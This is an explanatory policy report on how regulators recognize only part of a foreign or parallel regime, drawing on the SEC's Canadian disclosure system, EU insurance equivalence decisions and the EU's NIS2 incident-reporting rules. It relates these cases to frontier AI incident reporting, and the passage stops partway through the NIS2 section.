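# Partial recognition of foreign regulatory regimes, and whether frontier AI incident reporting could be recognized on its own

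## What it means to recognize part of a foreign regime

Regulatory recognition means that a regulator accepts compliance with another jurisdiction's rules in place of its own. A firm that operates in two countries usually answers to two regulators, often about the same matter, and recognition reduces the duplication. A regulator can recognize a whole foreign regime, or it can accept the foreign rules on one kind of duty and keep its own rules on everything else. Financial regulators have done this for decades. Governments now face the same choice for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Several jurisdictions require developers to report safety incidents and publish safety frameworks. A government might accept incident reports made elsewhere while keeping its own rules on frameworks.

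A hypothetical brokerage firm does business in countries A and B. Both require it to appoint a compliance officer, keep records of its transactions and send the regulator periodic reports, under rules that are similar but not identical. A requires records to be kept for seven years and B for five, in different formats, so the firm keeps two archives. B's regulator then decides that A's records rule is good enough. The firm can now drop the second archive, because keeping records in A's format for seven years also meets its records duty in B. It must still have a compliance officer who satisfies B's requirements and send B's regulator a separate report on B's form.

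A less visible change concerns enforcement. Suppose the firm destroys its archive after six years, which breaks A's rule but would have been allowed under B's own rule. Whether B's regulator can do anything about it depends on how B wrote the recognition.

In this example, B is the recognizing regime and A is the recognized regime. B has granted category-level recognition, which means it accepts A's rules for only one kind of duty. The compliance officer and the report are residual duties, which are the recognizing regime's duties that still apply. US financial regulators call it substituted compliance when a firm meets a US duty by complying with a comparable foreign one. A comparability determination is the formal finding that the foreign rule is close enough.

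Not everyone uses these terms in the same way. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's securities regulators, published a toolkit of cross-border approaches in 2015. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *IOSCO publishes final report on cross border regulation* (2015), recognition in the toolkit can extend to a foreign regime "or parts thereof". A later IOSCO report classifies substituted compliance as national treatment rather than recognition. National treatment means holding foreign firms to the same rules as domestic ones, so this classification makes sense if the domestic duty stays in force and the firm meets it in another way. Other writers count substituted compliance as a form of recognition, and this wider usage is more convenient for comparing cases.

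### Exemption, harmonization and preemption

When state B recognizes state A's rule, B relieves a firm of B's rule only because the firm follows A's. *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* (Verdier 2011) defines mutual recognition as an understanding between states that each will treat the other's regulation as an adequate substitute for its own, so that firms complying with one state's rules get an exemption from "some or all" of the other's. Recognition is easy to confuse with ordinary exemption, partly because it often takes the legal form of one. But if B simply exempted small foreign brokers from keeping records, the exemption would apply whatever A required.

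Harmonization makes the rules the same, while recognition leaves them different. Recognition can still be useful after harmonization because identical rules can produce duplicate work. Verdier points out that a company selling securities in two countries with the same disclosure requirements might still have to file twice, pay two fees, hire lawyers in both places and answer two sets of questions from agency staff. Similarly, a common form for incident reports does not determine how many agencies a firm must send it to.

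Under preemption, federal law displaces state law whether or not the state agrees. The state does not judge whether the federal rule is an adequate substitute, and it cannot attach conditions or later restore its own rule. A firm may at first notice little difference between preemption and recognition, since the state rule stops applying to it either way. But if the federal rule turns out to be weak, a state that had recognized it could withdraw that recognition.

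### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

The label on an arrangement tells a reader very little about how it works. Five questions get at most of what matters:

1. For which duties does the recognizing regime accept compliance with the other regime's rules?
2. What test must those rules pass?
3. Which duties remain?
4. What information does the recognizing regulator still receive?
5. Who punishes a breach?

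As Verdier describes it, an arrangement that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) signed with Australia in August 2008 settled all five questions fairly definitely. It let stock exchanges and broker-dealers apply for exemption from the other country's regulatory requirements. The test was whether the two regulatory systems were comparable, which agency staff judged by their core principles and how each system put them into effect, with a new review at least every five years. Ethiopis Tafara and Robert Peterson, the SEC officials whose 2007 proposal lay behind the program, accepted that a foreign system could pass even if it protected investors less extensively than the American one.

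A good deal of US law still applied to exempted Australian firms. They remained subject to US anti-fraud rules and had to tell US investors that US regulation did not generally cover them. Australian broker-dealers could deal only with "qualified investors", meaning certain financial institutions, and companies and individuals with at least $25 million in investments. The two agencies also signed a side agreement under which each could ask the other for examination reports, financial data and trading records, and had to give advance notice of pending regulatory changes and of enforcement actions against exempted firms. Australian authorities remained responsible for enforcing Australian rules, while the SEC kept its power to act against fraud and to bring administrative proceedings.

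When Verdier wrote, nobody had used the arrangement and the SEC had granted no exemptions. The financial crisis had intervened, and several of the program's supporters had left the agency. The arrangement is therefore good evidence of what safeguards regulators think they need before they waive a rule, but it doesn't show whether those safeguards work.

### What the literature means by managed recognition

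The idea that regulators can adjust how much they recognize has its fullest statement in work on trade. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, argue that recognition is always conditional in practice, and they call it "managed" for that reason. (They write "host" country for the recognizing regime and "home" country for the recognized one.) On their account it can vary along four dimensions:

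- Prior conditions: how equivalent two systems must be before recognition starts.
- Automaticity: whether a firm or professional gets the benefit straight away or must first pass some further check.
- Scope: how much of the market recognition opens.
- Guarantees after the fact: monitoring, dispute settlement and, in the last resort, withdrawal.

Regulators can trade off the scope of recognition against the checks they attach to it. Two agencies that do not yet trust each other's systems can begin with a narrow scope and extra checks, then widen the scope and ease the checks as they learn more.

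By "scope", Nicolaidis and Shaffer mostly mean the extent of market access, not the choice among kinds of duty. Their examples include which activities a bank may carry on, which customers an insurer may serve, and whether a professional may practise permanently or only for a time. Some examples are closer to a choice among duties, such as whether recognition covers only a financial firm's initial entry or its ongoing supervision as well. But they place residual requirements under "automaticity". One of their examples there is a regulator that accepts foreign test data and inspection reports on a product but keeps the final approval for itself. This is effectively category-level recognition, though they do not call it that.

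Verdier cites them on adjusting the scope of recognition, and the phrase "some or all" in Verdier's definition allows for recognizing only part of a regime. That article is mainly about the institutions states need to sustain a recognition agreement. Both works support the claim that regulators limit recognition deliberately, but neither gives a detailed account of which duties a regulator should recognize first.

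Nicolaidis and Shaffer discuss one form of partial recognition at length, and it went badly. Under a 1997 agreement covering six sectors, among them medical devices and telecommunications equipment, the United States and the EU largely accepted each other's testing bodies while each kept its own product standards. A European laboratory could certify that a device met American standards, but it had to learn those standards as well as the European ones, and manufacturers could still face two rounds of testing and even separate production lines. In August 2004 the European Commission concluded that agreements of this type had proven unattainable and that better ones would rest on equivalent or common standards. Nicolaidis and Shaffer allow that further experience might change that conclusion. Still, the difficulty looks general, because a test always measures against some standard, and recognizing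 the test alone left much of the duplicate work in place. A records duty is much easier to separate from the requirements around it.

### Why regulators recognize only part

Regulators are reluctant to hand over duties that protect people in their own territory. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe a similar division of labour as traditional in trade, where the importing country regulates the product its consumers will encounter and the exporting country regulates how the factory makes it. The SEC's arrangement with Australia follows a somewhat similar logic, since the SEC retained its fraud rules and kept Australian brokers away from ordinary investors.

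Regulators that recognize part of a foreign regime can keep too much power to impose their own rules. In the early 1990s the EU let banks, insurers and investment firms authorized in one member state operate in the others without a second authorization, but the receiving states could still impose certain requirements for the "general good". Verdier reports that they used this power freely. Investment firms faced burdensome local rules on how to deal with customers. Companies that wanted to use one prospectus across Europe were asked for additional information and a full translation, and few went ahead. The EU eventually took away much of the states' discretion and moved towards harmonization by writing detailed common rules.

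Regulators can also keep too little oversight, as Iceland shows. Its banks had access to the common market, and EU rules required Iceland to insure deposits up to a minimum amount but did not specify how to fund the insurance. Iceland was responsible for supervising the insurance fund. When the banks failed in 2008, the claims of British and Dutch depositors exceeded the fund's reserves by several orders of magnitude, and much of the harm fell outside Iceland.

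Similarity also matters, but it is hard to judge. A regulator that has read a foreign statute still cannot easily tell whether the foreign agency has enough competent staff, whether politicians interfere with it, or whether it makes an effort when the victims are foreigners. Verdier finds this problem more acute in later agreements, which recognized foreign supervision of firms, than in earlier ones, which recognized foreign rules on such things as prospectuses. If that is right, a duty that produces a document anyone can inspect should be easier to recognize than one that depends on a supervisor's diligence.

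Recognition also depends on whether the regulator itself needs what the duty produces. Firms keep records until someone asks for them, so a regulator that accepts a foreign records rule loses little as long as it can still ask. A report is different because its purpose is to give the regulator information. Recognizing a foreign report can mean letting the firm send both regulators the same document, which saves paperwork. It can also mean letting the firm send it only to the foreign regulator, in which case the recognizing regulator depends on that agency to pass it on. Verdier notes that agencies keep substantial discretion to refuse under the ordinary international standards for cooperation. The SEC and its Australian counterpart negotiated a stronger arrangement for that reason.

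Agencies sometimes recognize some duties and not others for less principled reasons, which may include who asked for recognition. In the 1997 US–EU agreement, according to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, American trade officials pushed for recognition, while the Food and Drug Administration and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration obstructed it where they thought it might compromise their missions. No American industry group pressed for recognition for electrical safety equipment, because most US producers already managed the domestic requirements without much trouble.

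### Recognition without two countries

Recognition can also happen within a country or within the EU. The frontier AI laws of California and New York let each state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, and a report that a firm has made under one EU law can count under another. Nicolaidis and Shaffer note that the parties to recognition can be units of a federation as well as sovereign states. The mechanics are comparable, and all five questions still have answers, because in each case a firm meets a duty under one body of law by complying with another, on terms that someone has to write down.

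Verdier's analysis of the politics applies less well to a US state that accepts a federal report. In that analysis, countries trade access to each other's markets, and each is tempted to enjoy the access without regulating its own firms properly, as the bargain requires. The US state gets no market access in return for accepting the report, and the federal agency already answers to the same public. However, the federal government can preempt state law, which no foreign country can do.

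Three duties matter most in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out their protocols for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, often as part of a longer document called a system card. They must also send the government an incident report when a critical safety incident occurs, as defined by each law. A regulator in another jurisdiction can read the frameworks and transparency reports because they are public, but if it recognizes incident reports made to another government, it has to arrange to see them.

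## Canadian disclosure documents in US securities offerings

Companies that sell shares or bonds to the public have to publish a prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and the risks to investors. A company selling in two countries normally writes one under each country's rules and takes each through a separate review. Since 1991, the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS) has let certain Canadian companies sell in the United States with a prospectus written under Canadian rules and reviewed by Canadian regulators.

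The SEC announced its rules on 30 May 1991, and they took effect on 1 July, according to the California Department of Corporations' *Procedural Accommodations Under the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System* (1991). Canadian regulators adopted matching rules for US companies that sell securities in Canada. The British Columbia Securities Commission's *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System* (1998) describes the system as a joint initiative to reduce duplicative regulation.

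The SEC accepts Canadian rules on what a prospectus must contain and mostly leaves it to Canadian regulators to check that each prospectus follows them. It could have accepted the rules and still had its own staff do the checking. Because it mostly doesn't, it depends on the Canadian regulators' diligence as well as the content of their rules.

### One offering, step by step

A mining company listed in Toronto that wants to sell new shares to investors in Canada and the United States would probably use Form F-10, the general-purpose form. *Leveraging The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System*, a law firm's guide published on Mondaq, sets out the main conditions. The company must be incorporated under Canadian federal or provincial law and must have been subject to a Canadian regulator's continuous disclosure rules for at least 12 months. Its public float, meaning the market value of the shares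 held by people unaffiliated with the company, must be at least US$75 million. Registered investment companies cannot use the system.

The company must also be a foreign private issuer, the US legal category for non-governmental foreign companies without strong American ties. The SEC's *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025) explains that a foreign company qualifies if US residents hold no more than half of its voting securities. If they hold more than half, it qualifies only if US citizens and residents do not make up a majority of its executive officers or directors, no more than half of its assets are in the United States, and it does not run its business mainly from there. A company has to meet the form's conditions only when it first files. It can go ahead even if it will no longer qualify when the sale closes, as confirmed by SEC staff answers that PwC reproduces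 in *Form F-10*.

The company then files its prospectus with its principal regulator in Canada and, at the same time, files a US version with the SEC. The US version consists mostly of the Canadian document. The Canadian regulator reviews the prospectus. The SEC may also review it, but according to the Mondaq guide, it generally defers to the Canadian regulator unless it has reason to believe the disclosure has a problem.

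A US registration statement must become "effective" before the company can complete its sales. Under the SEC's Rule 467, *Effectiveness of registration statements and post-effective amendments thereto*, a Form F-10 for an offering in both countries takes effect as soon as the company files it, unless the company has marked it as preliminary. So the company can file a preliminary version, wait for the Canadian review to finish, and then file a final version that takes effect at once. If the company is selling only in the United States, the rule provides for the SEC to make the filing effective as soon as practicable after it learns that the Canadian regulator has cleared it. According to the Mondaq guide, the fastest cases take three to four business days.

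Recognition continues after the sale. The company can send the SEC its Canadian annual disclosure under cover of Form 40-F. The form is due on the day the information is due in Canada, and it has the same 12-month and $75 million tests.

None of this bound the US states, which have their own securities laws. California's regulator issued a separate release in July 1991 that adjusted its procedures to accommodate companies using the new forms.

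### Recognized content and retained liability

The SEC kept nearly all of its enforcement power. It says in the concept release that the MJDS "does not include deference on enforcement matters". A company that uses the system must appoint a US person as its agent for service of process, so that a plaintiff or the SEC can deliver legal papers without going through Canada. The company must also consent to service of administrative subpoenas and undertake to help SEC staff when they make inquiries.

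These conditions are stricter than those for most foreign companies. The SEC notes that only a limited subset of foreign private issuers must appoint an agent and formally consent to service, and that foreign secrecy and data privacy laws can obstruct enforcement against the rest. MJDS companies thus get more relief on disclosure than other foreign companies, but it is easier to take legal action against them.

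Investors also keep their rights under US law. The Canadian prospectus becomes part of a registration statement under the Securities Act of 1933. That Act lets buyers sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules require or that is needed to keep the rest from being misleading. The general US rules against securities fraud also apply.

Suppose US rules call for a table that Canadian rules don't. The mining company can leave the table out of its prospectus without breaking a US disclosure rule, because the SEC has accepted the Canadian list of contents. But suppose the prospectus also claims that the company has a permit for its main mine, when the government refused it, and the Canadian regulator misses this and clears the document. Following the Canadian form is no defence to a false statement, so American buyers can still sue in a US court and the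 SEC can bring its own case, whatever the Canadian authorities decide.

So the United States accepts Canadian rules on what the document must contain but applies its own liability law to whether the document is true. The two can overlap if the missing table would have revealed something that made the rest of the prospectus misleading, because US liability law could then require, in effect, what the recognized disclosure rules did not. In most cases, though, they are easy to separate, because a court can decide whether a statement is true without asking which country's rules required it. The same would hold for other published documents, including frontier AI frameworks.

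The SEC also loses no information. The company files the whole prospectus with the SEC at about the same time as with the Canadian regulator, and investors can read it too. If the SEC later doubts a document, it doesn't need to request a copy from Canada.

### The duty to reconcile accounts

Financial statements were harder to recognize because the same business can report different profits under different accounting rules, and an American investor comparing a Canadian company with a US one may not notice. A reconciliation deals with this by showing how the main figures would change under US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP).

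The SEC required reconciliation for some MJDS offerings and waived it for others:

| Form | Main use | Canadian reporting history | Reconciliation to US GAAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-7 | Rights offers to existing shareholders | 36 months | No |
| F-8 and F-80 | Offers to exchange one company's securities for another's | 36 months | No |
| F-9 (discontinued at the end of 2012) | Investment-grade securities | 12 months | No |
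| F-10 | Other offerings | 12 months | Yes, unless the accounts follow US GAAP or international standards as explained below |

The SEC seems to have granted each reconciliation waiver where some other protection was available, much as Nicolaidis and Shaffer say regulators trade the scope of recognition against safeguards. A rights offer lets existing shareholders buy more shares, usually in proportion to what they already own. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, Canadian companies would otherwise pay off their US shareholders in cash to avoid registering in the United States, so requiring reconciliation might have left those shareholders with no offer at all. The company also needed three years of Canadian reporting instead of one. Form F-9 required the shorter reporting history, but the securities needed an investment-grade rating. The SEC's *Amendments to the Multijurisdictional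 Disclosure System for Canadian Issuers* (1994) went further and accepted ratings from agencies that Canadian regulators recognized.

The reconciliation duty for Form F-10 shrank for a different reason. In December 2007 the SEC stopped requiring reconciliation from foreign private issuers whose accounts followed International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) as issued by the International Accounting Standards Board. Canada moved most of its listed companies to IFRS for financial years beginning in 2011, so Canadian companies using those standards no longer had to reconcile their accounts.

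Canadian companies no longer had to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP once Canada adopted IFRS, which the SEC already accepted from foreign companies generally. Harmonization thus removed a duty that recognition had left in place, and the SEC never had to decide that the old Canadian accounting rules were good enough for these offerings. According to the concept release, a company that uses a local variant of IFRS must still reconcile its accounts.

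### Why Canada, and how much companies use the system

Richard Breeden, the SEC's chairman in 1991, presented the system mainly as a way to make raising money cheaper. In *Opening Statement*, Breeden (1991) said that companies from both countries would be able to offer securities in a North American market, not only in their national ones. In its 1989 proposal, the SEC had stressed how similar the two countries' systems were, citing Canada's mature markets and strong regulatory tradition, a shared aim of protecting investors through disclosure, and cooperation on enforcement under a memorandum signed in 1988. The number of Canadian companies already in US markets also mattered. After comparing the two sets of regulations, the SEC concluded that Canadian documents from eligible companies were "fully adequate for the protection of U.S. investors".

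This was a test of the Canadian system as a whole, with extra conditions on each company. It did not require the two countries' rules to match item by item.

The best figures on use are in the concept release, for which SEC staff counted the companies that filed annual reports on Form 40-F for each financial year from 2003 to 2023. For 2023, 146 companies filed on Form 40-F, compared with 967 foreign companies that filed on Form 20-F, the ordinary annual form for foreign private issuers. The number of Form 40-F filers fluctuated over the two decades without a clear trend.

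Offerings are less common. About 52 companies file Form F-10 each year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Eyes Extension for Canadian Stock Registration Form* (2026), which summarizes an SEC notice of January 2026. The SEC estimates that each filing takes about 30 hours of work and that the companies together spend a little over $700,000 a year on outside professionals, or roughly $13,500 per company. These paperwork estimates probably leave out most of the cost of preparing the prospectus for Canada, since the company has to do that anyway.

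The numbers show that Canadian companies have kept using the system for decades. They don't show whether it made capital cheaper, which was Breeden's main argument, because a count of filers can't establish how many would have come to the US market without it. The count also doesn't measure whether misleading Canadian prospectuses harmed American investors more than misleading US ones did.

### Objections to the system

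Using Canadian disclosure documents saves companies less because they remain liable in the United States for false statements. A company that could be sued there has good reason to hire American lawyers to check its prospectus, even if no American regulator will read it. But without that liability, US investors would have to rely on Canadian review and Canadian remedies. The liability makes it easier for the SEC to skip its own review, and giving up both protections would be a much bigger step than giving up review alone.

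The size and history tests also shut out smaller and newer Canadian companies. The usual defence is that investors and analysts already follow established companies and are more likely to catch their mistakes. In May 2026, the SEC proposed dropping a 12-month reporting test and a US$75 million float test from Form S-3, a short registration form for domestic companies. Torys' *SEC delivers on promise of reforms* (2026) reports that the agency did not extend this change to foreign private issuers. If the SEC adopts the proposal, a small Canadian company would still have to pass a size test to use the MJDS, while a small US company could use Form S-3 without one. The comparison is imperfect because Form S-3 companies follow US disclosure rules, while the MJDS tests determine who may follow foreign ones instead. But companies use the MJDS partly for its speed, and the same proposals would let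 many more US companies register securities automatically, without SEC review.

A finding of adequacy can also go out of date. The SEC made its comparison before the 1991 adoption and says it has monitored the system since, including changes in law and policy. But in discussing possible new recognition systems, it warns that staff might be slow to respond when a foreign country changes its rules. It also says that reversing a favourable assessment of a foreign regime could be "highly disruptive to issuers". A regulator may therefore hesitate to withdraw recognition even when it has grounds to.

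The SEC has not extended the MJDS to other countries. In 1991 it called Canada the "logical first partner", which suggests that it expected more partners. It considered further arrangements in 2008, including the unused one with Australia, but in 2025 it still described the MJDS as its current, limited form of mutual recognition for company disclosure. It has accepted foreign rules on narrower subjects. In 2020, for example, it used comparability to justify substituted compliance for reports on payments by companies that extract natural resources.

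### The 2025 review and the 2026 proposals

The SEC's 2025 review was about other foreign companies. When the agency designed its concessions for foreign private issuers, it assumed that most of these companies faced meaningful regulation at home and traded on foreign markets. By 2023, the most common place of incorporation among Form 20-F filers was the Cayman Islands, and the most common headquarters was mainland China. Almost 55% of these filers had at least 99% of their share trading in the United States. In its concept release, the SEC therefore asked whether to narrow the definition of a foreign private issuer, perhaps by requiring a minimum amount of foreign trading or a listing on a major foreign exchange.

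It left MJDS companies out of this analysis and said it was not seeking comment on changes to the system. It did ask whether the MJDS would be a good model for new recognition arrangements and whether the system raised any problems for investor protection.

Canadian companies could still lose access indirectly, because they must be foreign private issuers to use the MJDS forms. *Concept Release* (2025), by the law firm Davies, warned of "collateral damage" if a new definition of that status excluded some of them. For example, a Canadian company whose shares trade mostly in New York might fail a foreign-trading test, even though Canadian regulators supervised its disclosure as closely as before.

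The system is intact so far. Torys expects it to remain so and thinks the SEC might extend similar arrangements to other countries. According to Mondaq's *Client Update*, the SEC's 2026 agenda lists October 2026 as the expected date for the next step, a proposed rule on foreign private issuer eligibility.

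## Three separate equivalence decisions in EU insurance law

The EU's main insurance law splits recognition of a foreign country into three decisions, which cover reinsurance, the capital of insurance groups and the supervision of those groups. A country can therefore be recognized for one purpose but not another. The SEC, by contrast, based the MJDS on a single judgment about Canadian disclosure.

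Solvency II, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), has applied since January 2016. It sets how much capital an insurer must hold in case claims or investment losses are worse than expected, and has rules on management and reporting. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether a foreign country's rules are "equivalent", with advice from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance agency.

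### What an insurer gains from each decision

Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. A French insurer that covers houses against floods might pay a Swiss reinsurer to take on part of the losses, which lets the French insurer hold less capital. If the Commission has found the reinsurer's country equivalent under Article 172, EU supervisors must treat the contract like one with an EU reinsurer, and member states can't require the reinsurer to pledge assets as security. Without that decision, a member state can require pledged assets or a local branch, and the French insurer may have to hold more capital under the same contract.

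Article 227 deals with EU groups that own insurers abroad. EU law requires the group as a whole, as well as each company in it, to have enough capital. Under the Directive's title on *Supervision of insurance and reinsurance undertakings in a group*, member states may let a group use a foreign subsidiary's capital and capital requirement as calculated under local rules, if those rules are equivalent. Otherwise the group has to recalculate the subsidiary's figures under Solvency II.

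Article 260 deals with foreign groups that own insurers in the EU. If the foreign country's group supervision is equivalent, EU supervisors rely on that country's authorities to oversee the group as a whole, but still supervise the EU subsidiary themselves. If it isn't equivalent, Article 262 requires member states to apply the EU's group rules to the foreign parent or use another method, such as requiring the group to set up an EU holding company and supervising the group through that company.

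### Full, temporary and provisional decisions

A full decision has no end date and is available in all three areas, according to EIOPA's *International relations and equivalence*. A temporary decision was possible for reinsurance and group supervision, but only until the end of 2020, with a possible extension of up to one year. A provisional decision lasts ten years, can be renewed, and is available only for group solvency.

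| Country | Reinsurance (Article 172) | Group solvency (Article 227) | Group supervision (Article 260) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland | Full | Full | Full |
| Bermuda | Full | Full | Full |
| Japan | Temporary, since lapsed | Provisional, to end of 2035 | None |
| United States | None | Provisional, to end of 2035 | None |
| Brazil and Mexico | None | Provisional, to end of 2035 | None |
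| Australia and Canada | None | Provisional, ten-year term ended with 2025 | None |

The test for a provisional decision is much easier than for a full one. The Commission can grant provisional status to a country that fails the full criteria if the country has, or might adopt, a regime that could meet them. The country's existing rules must be risk-based and include requirements on capital, reporting and transparency. It also needs an independent supervisor bound by professional secrecy, and its law must in principle allow that supervisor to share confidential information with the EU.

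The Commission never granted temporary status for group supervision, which required a foreign country to commit to adopting an equivalent regime, draw up and fund a work programme, and report on its progress every year. Provisional status doesn't require a country to promise any reform.

Japan's temporary equivalence for reinsurance lapsed because its new capital rules, which take effect only for the financial year ending in March 2026, were not ready in time. EIOPA and the Japanese supervisor said jointly that the lapse was due to timing and did not reflect on the quality of Japanese supervision. Japan kept its provisional equivalence for group solvency throughout.

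All the provisional decisions in the table were due to expire at the end of 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) …/… on the renewal of the determination* (2024) renewed the United States' decision for another ten years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) …/… on the renewal of the determination* (2025) did the same for Brazil, Japan and Mexico, but it appeared in the EU's Official Journal only on 23 December 2025, about a week before the old decisions expired.

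The position of Australia and Canada is less clear. The European Commission's web page *What the EU is doing and why*, updated on the same day, lists no renewal for either country among its latest decisions, and EIOPA's overview still cites the 2015 decision. Unless the Commission has acted since, their provisional status has ended.

An EU group with a Canadian subsidiary would still have another route, because where the Commission has made no decision, the group supervisor (the national authority in charge of the group) can assess the foreign rules itself. EIOPA (2014) explained that such assessments are not just a temporary measure, since nobody expected the Commission to decide on every country. But the group supervisor has to apply the full criteria, and a country that has passed only the provisional test might not meet them.

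### An EU group with an American subsidiary

Suppose a German insurance group owns an insurer in Ohio. The figures are invented. The group's European companies have €550 million in capital and must hold €500 million under Solvency II. The Ohio company has €200 million in capital. US rules require it to hold €150 million, while Solvency II would require €300 million.

| | With US figures for the Ohio company | With Solvency II figures |
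| --- | --- | --- |
| Group capital | €750 million | €750 million |
| Group requirement | €650 million | €800 million |
| Result | €100 million surplus | €50 million shortfall |

If the group had to use Solvency II figures, it would need another €50 million of capital, even though the Ohio company already has more than US law requires. An American-owned competitor selling the same policies would not have to hold the extra capital.

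For simplicity, the example assumes that the Ohio company's capital is €200 million under both sets of rules, and that the European figure excludes the value of the group's stake in Ohio. It also adds up the requirements in both columns. Under the EU's standard method, a group consolidates its accounts and gets credit for diversification, which could reduce the €800 million, because heavy losses in Germany and Ohio are unlikely to happen at once. A group that uses US figures has to add the subsidiary separately and loses the credit, so some groups gain little from the decision.

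Supervisors also have to choose which US figure to use, because American states set four levels of required capital, and the regulator's response differs at each. In 2015, EIOPA advised supervisors to use the highest level where a country has several, which limits the advantage to the group.

The German parent remains under EU group supervision, and the decision changes only the figures for the Ohio company. Insurance Europe (2023), the industry's federation, points out that Solvency II's rules on governance, risk management and reporting still apply across the whole group. The German supervisor therefore still receives information about the Ohio business and can act if the group runs short of capital. Ohio's regulator enforces the US capital rules against the subsidiary.

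When an American group owns a German insurer, by contrast, the equivalence decision concerns who supervises the parent. If the Commission found US group supervision equivalent, the German supervisor would rely on American authorities for its view of the wider group. The Directive's conditions reflect this difference. Temporary status for group supervision required written arrangements for exchanging confidential information, but provisional status for group solvency requires only that foreign law allow such exchanges in principle.

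### Why the areas are separate, and where they connect

The three decisions can be separate because they concern different firms and different parts of a supervisor's work. In its decision on Switzerland, the European Commission explained that some criteria apply to several areas and others to only one. For reinsurance, the country must require firms to get the supervisor's authorization before they start business. For group supervision, the supervisor must have the legal power to decide which companies count as part of the group. A country might license reinsurers carefully but lack a proper law on groups, and that gap would be no reason to deny its reinsurers recognition. Illinois takes the opposite approach in its frontier AI law, granting recognition as a package that depends on several categories matching at once.

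The pattern of decisions also fits Verdier's view that foreign supervision is harder to recognize than foreign rules. Eight countries in the table have had a decision on group solvency, which mainly concerns a calculation. Only Switzerland and Bermuda have one on group supervision, which depends on how well a foreign agency does its job. But the pattern may instead reflect the EU's self-interest, since decisions on group solvency help EU companies, while decisions on group supervision mostly help foreign ones.

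The areas still affect each other. Weak capital rules would count against a country in both reinsurance and group solvency. Group solvency also matters when the EU doesn't recognize a country's group supervision. If EU supervisors then apply the EU's group rules to a foreign parent that is itself an insurer, Article 262 requires them to calculate its capital requirement on the principles of Article 227. A finding that the country's capital rules are equivalent can therefore reduce the burden on the group.

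The Commission never found US rules on reinsurance or group supervision equivalent, but a 2017 agreement between the EU and the United States has achieved much of what equivalence decisions in those areas would have done. The agreement bars EU authorities from extending group supervision to an American parent, though they can still supervise the part of the group under its top European company. It also gave both sides five years to stop requiring each other's reinsurers to post security or open local branches. A table of equivalence decisions therefore understates how much the EU recognizes, because it omits similar results reached by treaty.

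### Does provisional status reward large markets?

Critics suspect that the EU grants provisional status where its insurers do a lot of business, whether or not the foreign rules are similar to its own. *Demystifying Solvency II equivalence decisions* (Soussan, 2015) described the first round of provisional decisions as an exercise "largely to assist European groups". The Commission was fairly open about this aim. Its financial services commissioner, Jonathan Hill, said in a press release that the decisions would help European insurers compete in overseas markets (European Commission, 2015).

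The renewals partly support the suspicion. Both decisions describe the foreign capital rules, supervisors and secrecy laws, but neither compares how much capital those rules and Solvency II would require for the same risks. EIOPA's overview describes provisional status as available to countries making progress towards full equivalence, yet the Commission renewed the American decision after concluding that the facts it had relied on in 2015 had not changed.

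Lowet (2024), an EU affairs consultant, complained in *The EU extends the US provisional equivalence in the area of insurance* that the Commission had not explained how it assessed the criteria. The draft decision referred to an exchange of letters with EIOPA, but the final version did not. Lowet also asked why the United States got its renewal before other countries. The Commission said it already had all the information it needed on the United States and was waiting for EIOPA's assessments of the others.

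Insurance Europe replies that without provisional status, European insurers would be at a serious competitive disadvantage in markets that include some of the world's largest. It adds that their customers in those countries have the same capital protection as customers of any other local insurer, plus the benefit of the EU's governance and reporting rules. The federation represents the companies that gain, but its point about local customers seems right, since the Ohio company's policyholders are no worse off than those of its American competitors.

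The reply is less convincing for the group's European policyholders. In the invented example, using US figures lowers the group's capital requirement by €150 million. If the Ohio company then suffered large losses, the parent might use European money to rescue it. The German supervisor would probably anticipate the problem, because the group still has to report on its American business, but the group could have less capital to deal with it.

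The criticism that equivalence follows market importance is fair about provisional status, but similarity of rules mattered a good deal more for full equivalence. Insurance Insider's *Bermuda and Switzerland first to be assessed for SII equivalence* reports that EIOPA's predecessor surveyed foreign insurers before Solvency II took effect and found that the United States, Switzerland and Bermuda were all home to significant groups active in the EU. Switzerland already had a full solvency regime for groups and Bermuda planned rules equivalent to Solvency II, but an assessment of the United States was "some way off", partly because it would involve all the state regulators. Switzerland and Bermuda later obtained full equivalence, while the United States, a much larger market, did not.

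The Commission will soon have reason to look at the decisions again. Revised Solvency II rules, including rules on group solvency, are due to apply from 30 January 2027, according to MLex's *Final rules under insurance framework review issued by EU insurance regulator* (2026). A country that keeps its own rules unchanged could then be further from the EU's rules than when the Commission last renewed its status. The Commission has to review its provisional decisions regularly and can amend or repeal them at any time.

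## Recognition of cyber incident reports in the EU and the United States

Two cybersecurity laws, one in the EU and one in the United States, treat incident reporting as a separate category. Each lets a firm report an attack under a different law if that law's requirements are much the same. In the EU, one EU law applies in place of another, and in the United States, one federal agency relies on a report made to another, so neither arrangement involves a foreign government. Recognition should be easier within a single legal system, because the same legislature can write both sets of rules and order the authorities to cooperate.

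### When NIS2 gives way to a sector's own law

The EU's second directive on network and information security (NIS2), adopted in 2022, mainly covers medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and banking. These organizations must manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents to a national authority or a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which helps victims and warns others.

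Some sectors also have their own EU cybersecurity rules. Under Article 4 of NIS2, an organization follows its sector's law instead if that law's duties are "at least equivalent in effect". NIS2 still applies to any organization in the sector that the sector's law doesn't cover.

Article 4 has a separate test for each of two categories:

- **Risk management:** the security measures in the sector law must be at least equivalent in effect to those in NIS2.
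- **Incident notification:** the reporting duties must be at least equivalent in effect, and the NIS2 authorities must have "immediate access, where appropriate automatic and direct" to the reports.

A sector law could therefore count as equivalent to NIS2 for incident reporting but not for risk management. An organization would then report incidents under the sector law but still have to meet NIS2's risk-management requirements.

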